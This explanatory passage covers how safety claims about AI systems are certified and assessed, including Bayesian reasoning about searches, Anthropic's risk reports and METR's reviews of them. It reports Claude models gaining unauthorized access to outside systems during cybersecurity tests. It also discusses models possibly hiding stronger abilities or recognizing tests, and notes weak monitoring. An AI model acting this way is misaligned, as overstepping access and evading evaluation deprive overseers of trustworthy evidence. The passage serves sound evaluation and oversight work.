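If a safety claim has probability p = 0.9 of being true, and the certifier proves a fraction c = 0.91 of true claims and no false ones, a failed certification lowers that probability to 0.45. If a search that finds counterexamples to a fraction r = 0.9 of false claims then finds none for this one, the probability rises back to 0.89. When r is larger than c, finding neither a proof nor a counterexample makes the claim more likely to be true than it was at the start.

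The difficulty is knowing r. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search that missed a case. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. While gathering material for an outside evaluator, it discovered another set of transcripts with internet access that the search had left out, and these contained a fourth incident.

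Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the wider search, and they may have been easier to recognize than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

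A second option is to ask for a larger margin. In the earlier example of two ReLU terms that share one input, the bound from interval propagation was 0.5 below the true minimum of 0.2. If the designers raise that minimum to 0.75 by adding a constant, the same crude method gives a bound of 0.25 and proves the claim. Or suppose a drone must stay 5 metres from people and the verifier's bounds can be up to 3 metres too low. If the controller actually keeps 9 metres away, the verifier can prove that it keeps at least 6. A larger margin doesn't always help, since even M + 1000 is not a sum of squares.

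The evaluator can also accept a narrower claim. A developer could let a network like the one in Agarwal's experiment act only on inputs inside the boxes that interval propagation certified, and pass all other inputs to a simpler system. The evaluator then has to check that the narrower claim is still the one people care about, because narrowing a claim can widen the specification gap.

If none of this is enough and the stakes are high, the evaluator can require a certifiable design. This usually lowers accuracy, and no one yet knows how to build a certifiable large language model, so evaluators of these models currently have to work with undecided claims.

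### Residual doubt in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a certificate, it leaves room for doubt, because its conclusion can be a degree of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an early example for language models, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By the company's August 2026 report, the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

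Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight claims and gives many of them a verbal grade. It rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects its behaviour. If such misalignment exists, the report rates it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It separately lists ways the argument could be wrong. Models might hide stronger abilities than Anthropic believes they have, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, or they might recognize tests more often than they appear to.

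This is more informative than a single verdict, because a critic can dispute one step at a time. But the grades are only as useful as the probabilities behind them. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If they mean 0.5% and 70%, the chance is 0.15%, so two readers could agree on every grade and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 13.

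The grades also have to combine correctly. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence:

- experience with its earlier models;
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial;
- the particular way it trained the current models;
- an alignment assessment, which looks for misaligned behaviour.

Each piece of evidence alone supports only the conclusion that misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of misalignment would together divide the odds by 16. But experience with earlier models counts only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment depends on the same ability. If that ability is poor, several lines of evidence weaken at once.

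### Probably true but not established

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

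In the terms used above, p was high but the claim was still undecided. The reason p was high also matters, because a conclusion that relies on limited capabilities may stop being true when the developer trains a stronger model. Evidence that the models were well aligned, or that the safeguards could contain them if they were not, might have carried over to the next model.

METR lacked the evidence to be confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher level of risk. Suppose the initial probability of serious hidden misalignment is 20%. If an assessment that detects 90% of such cases finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If the assessment detects only 20% of them, the probability falls only to about 17%. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about an earlier alignment assessment, because a model could have recognized that it was being tested, which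 would have weakened the results.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in that part of the argument.

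METR (2026) separated the truth of a claim from the quality of the argument for it even more clearly in an earlier review, from May. It considered Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, and so recorded an undecided case as a verdict. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but still found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

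METR had much more access for its next review of the same topic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reasoning was still hard for others to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

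Unlike someone checking a sum of squares, readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the assessors' judgment as well as their honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers companies' current claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Evaluators should therefore spend less effort auditing those claims and more producing new evidence, starting from specific hypotheses about what could go wrong.
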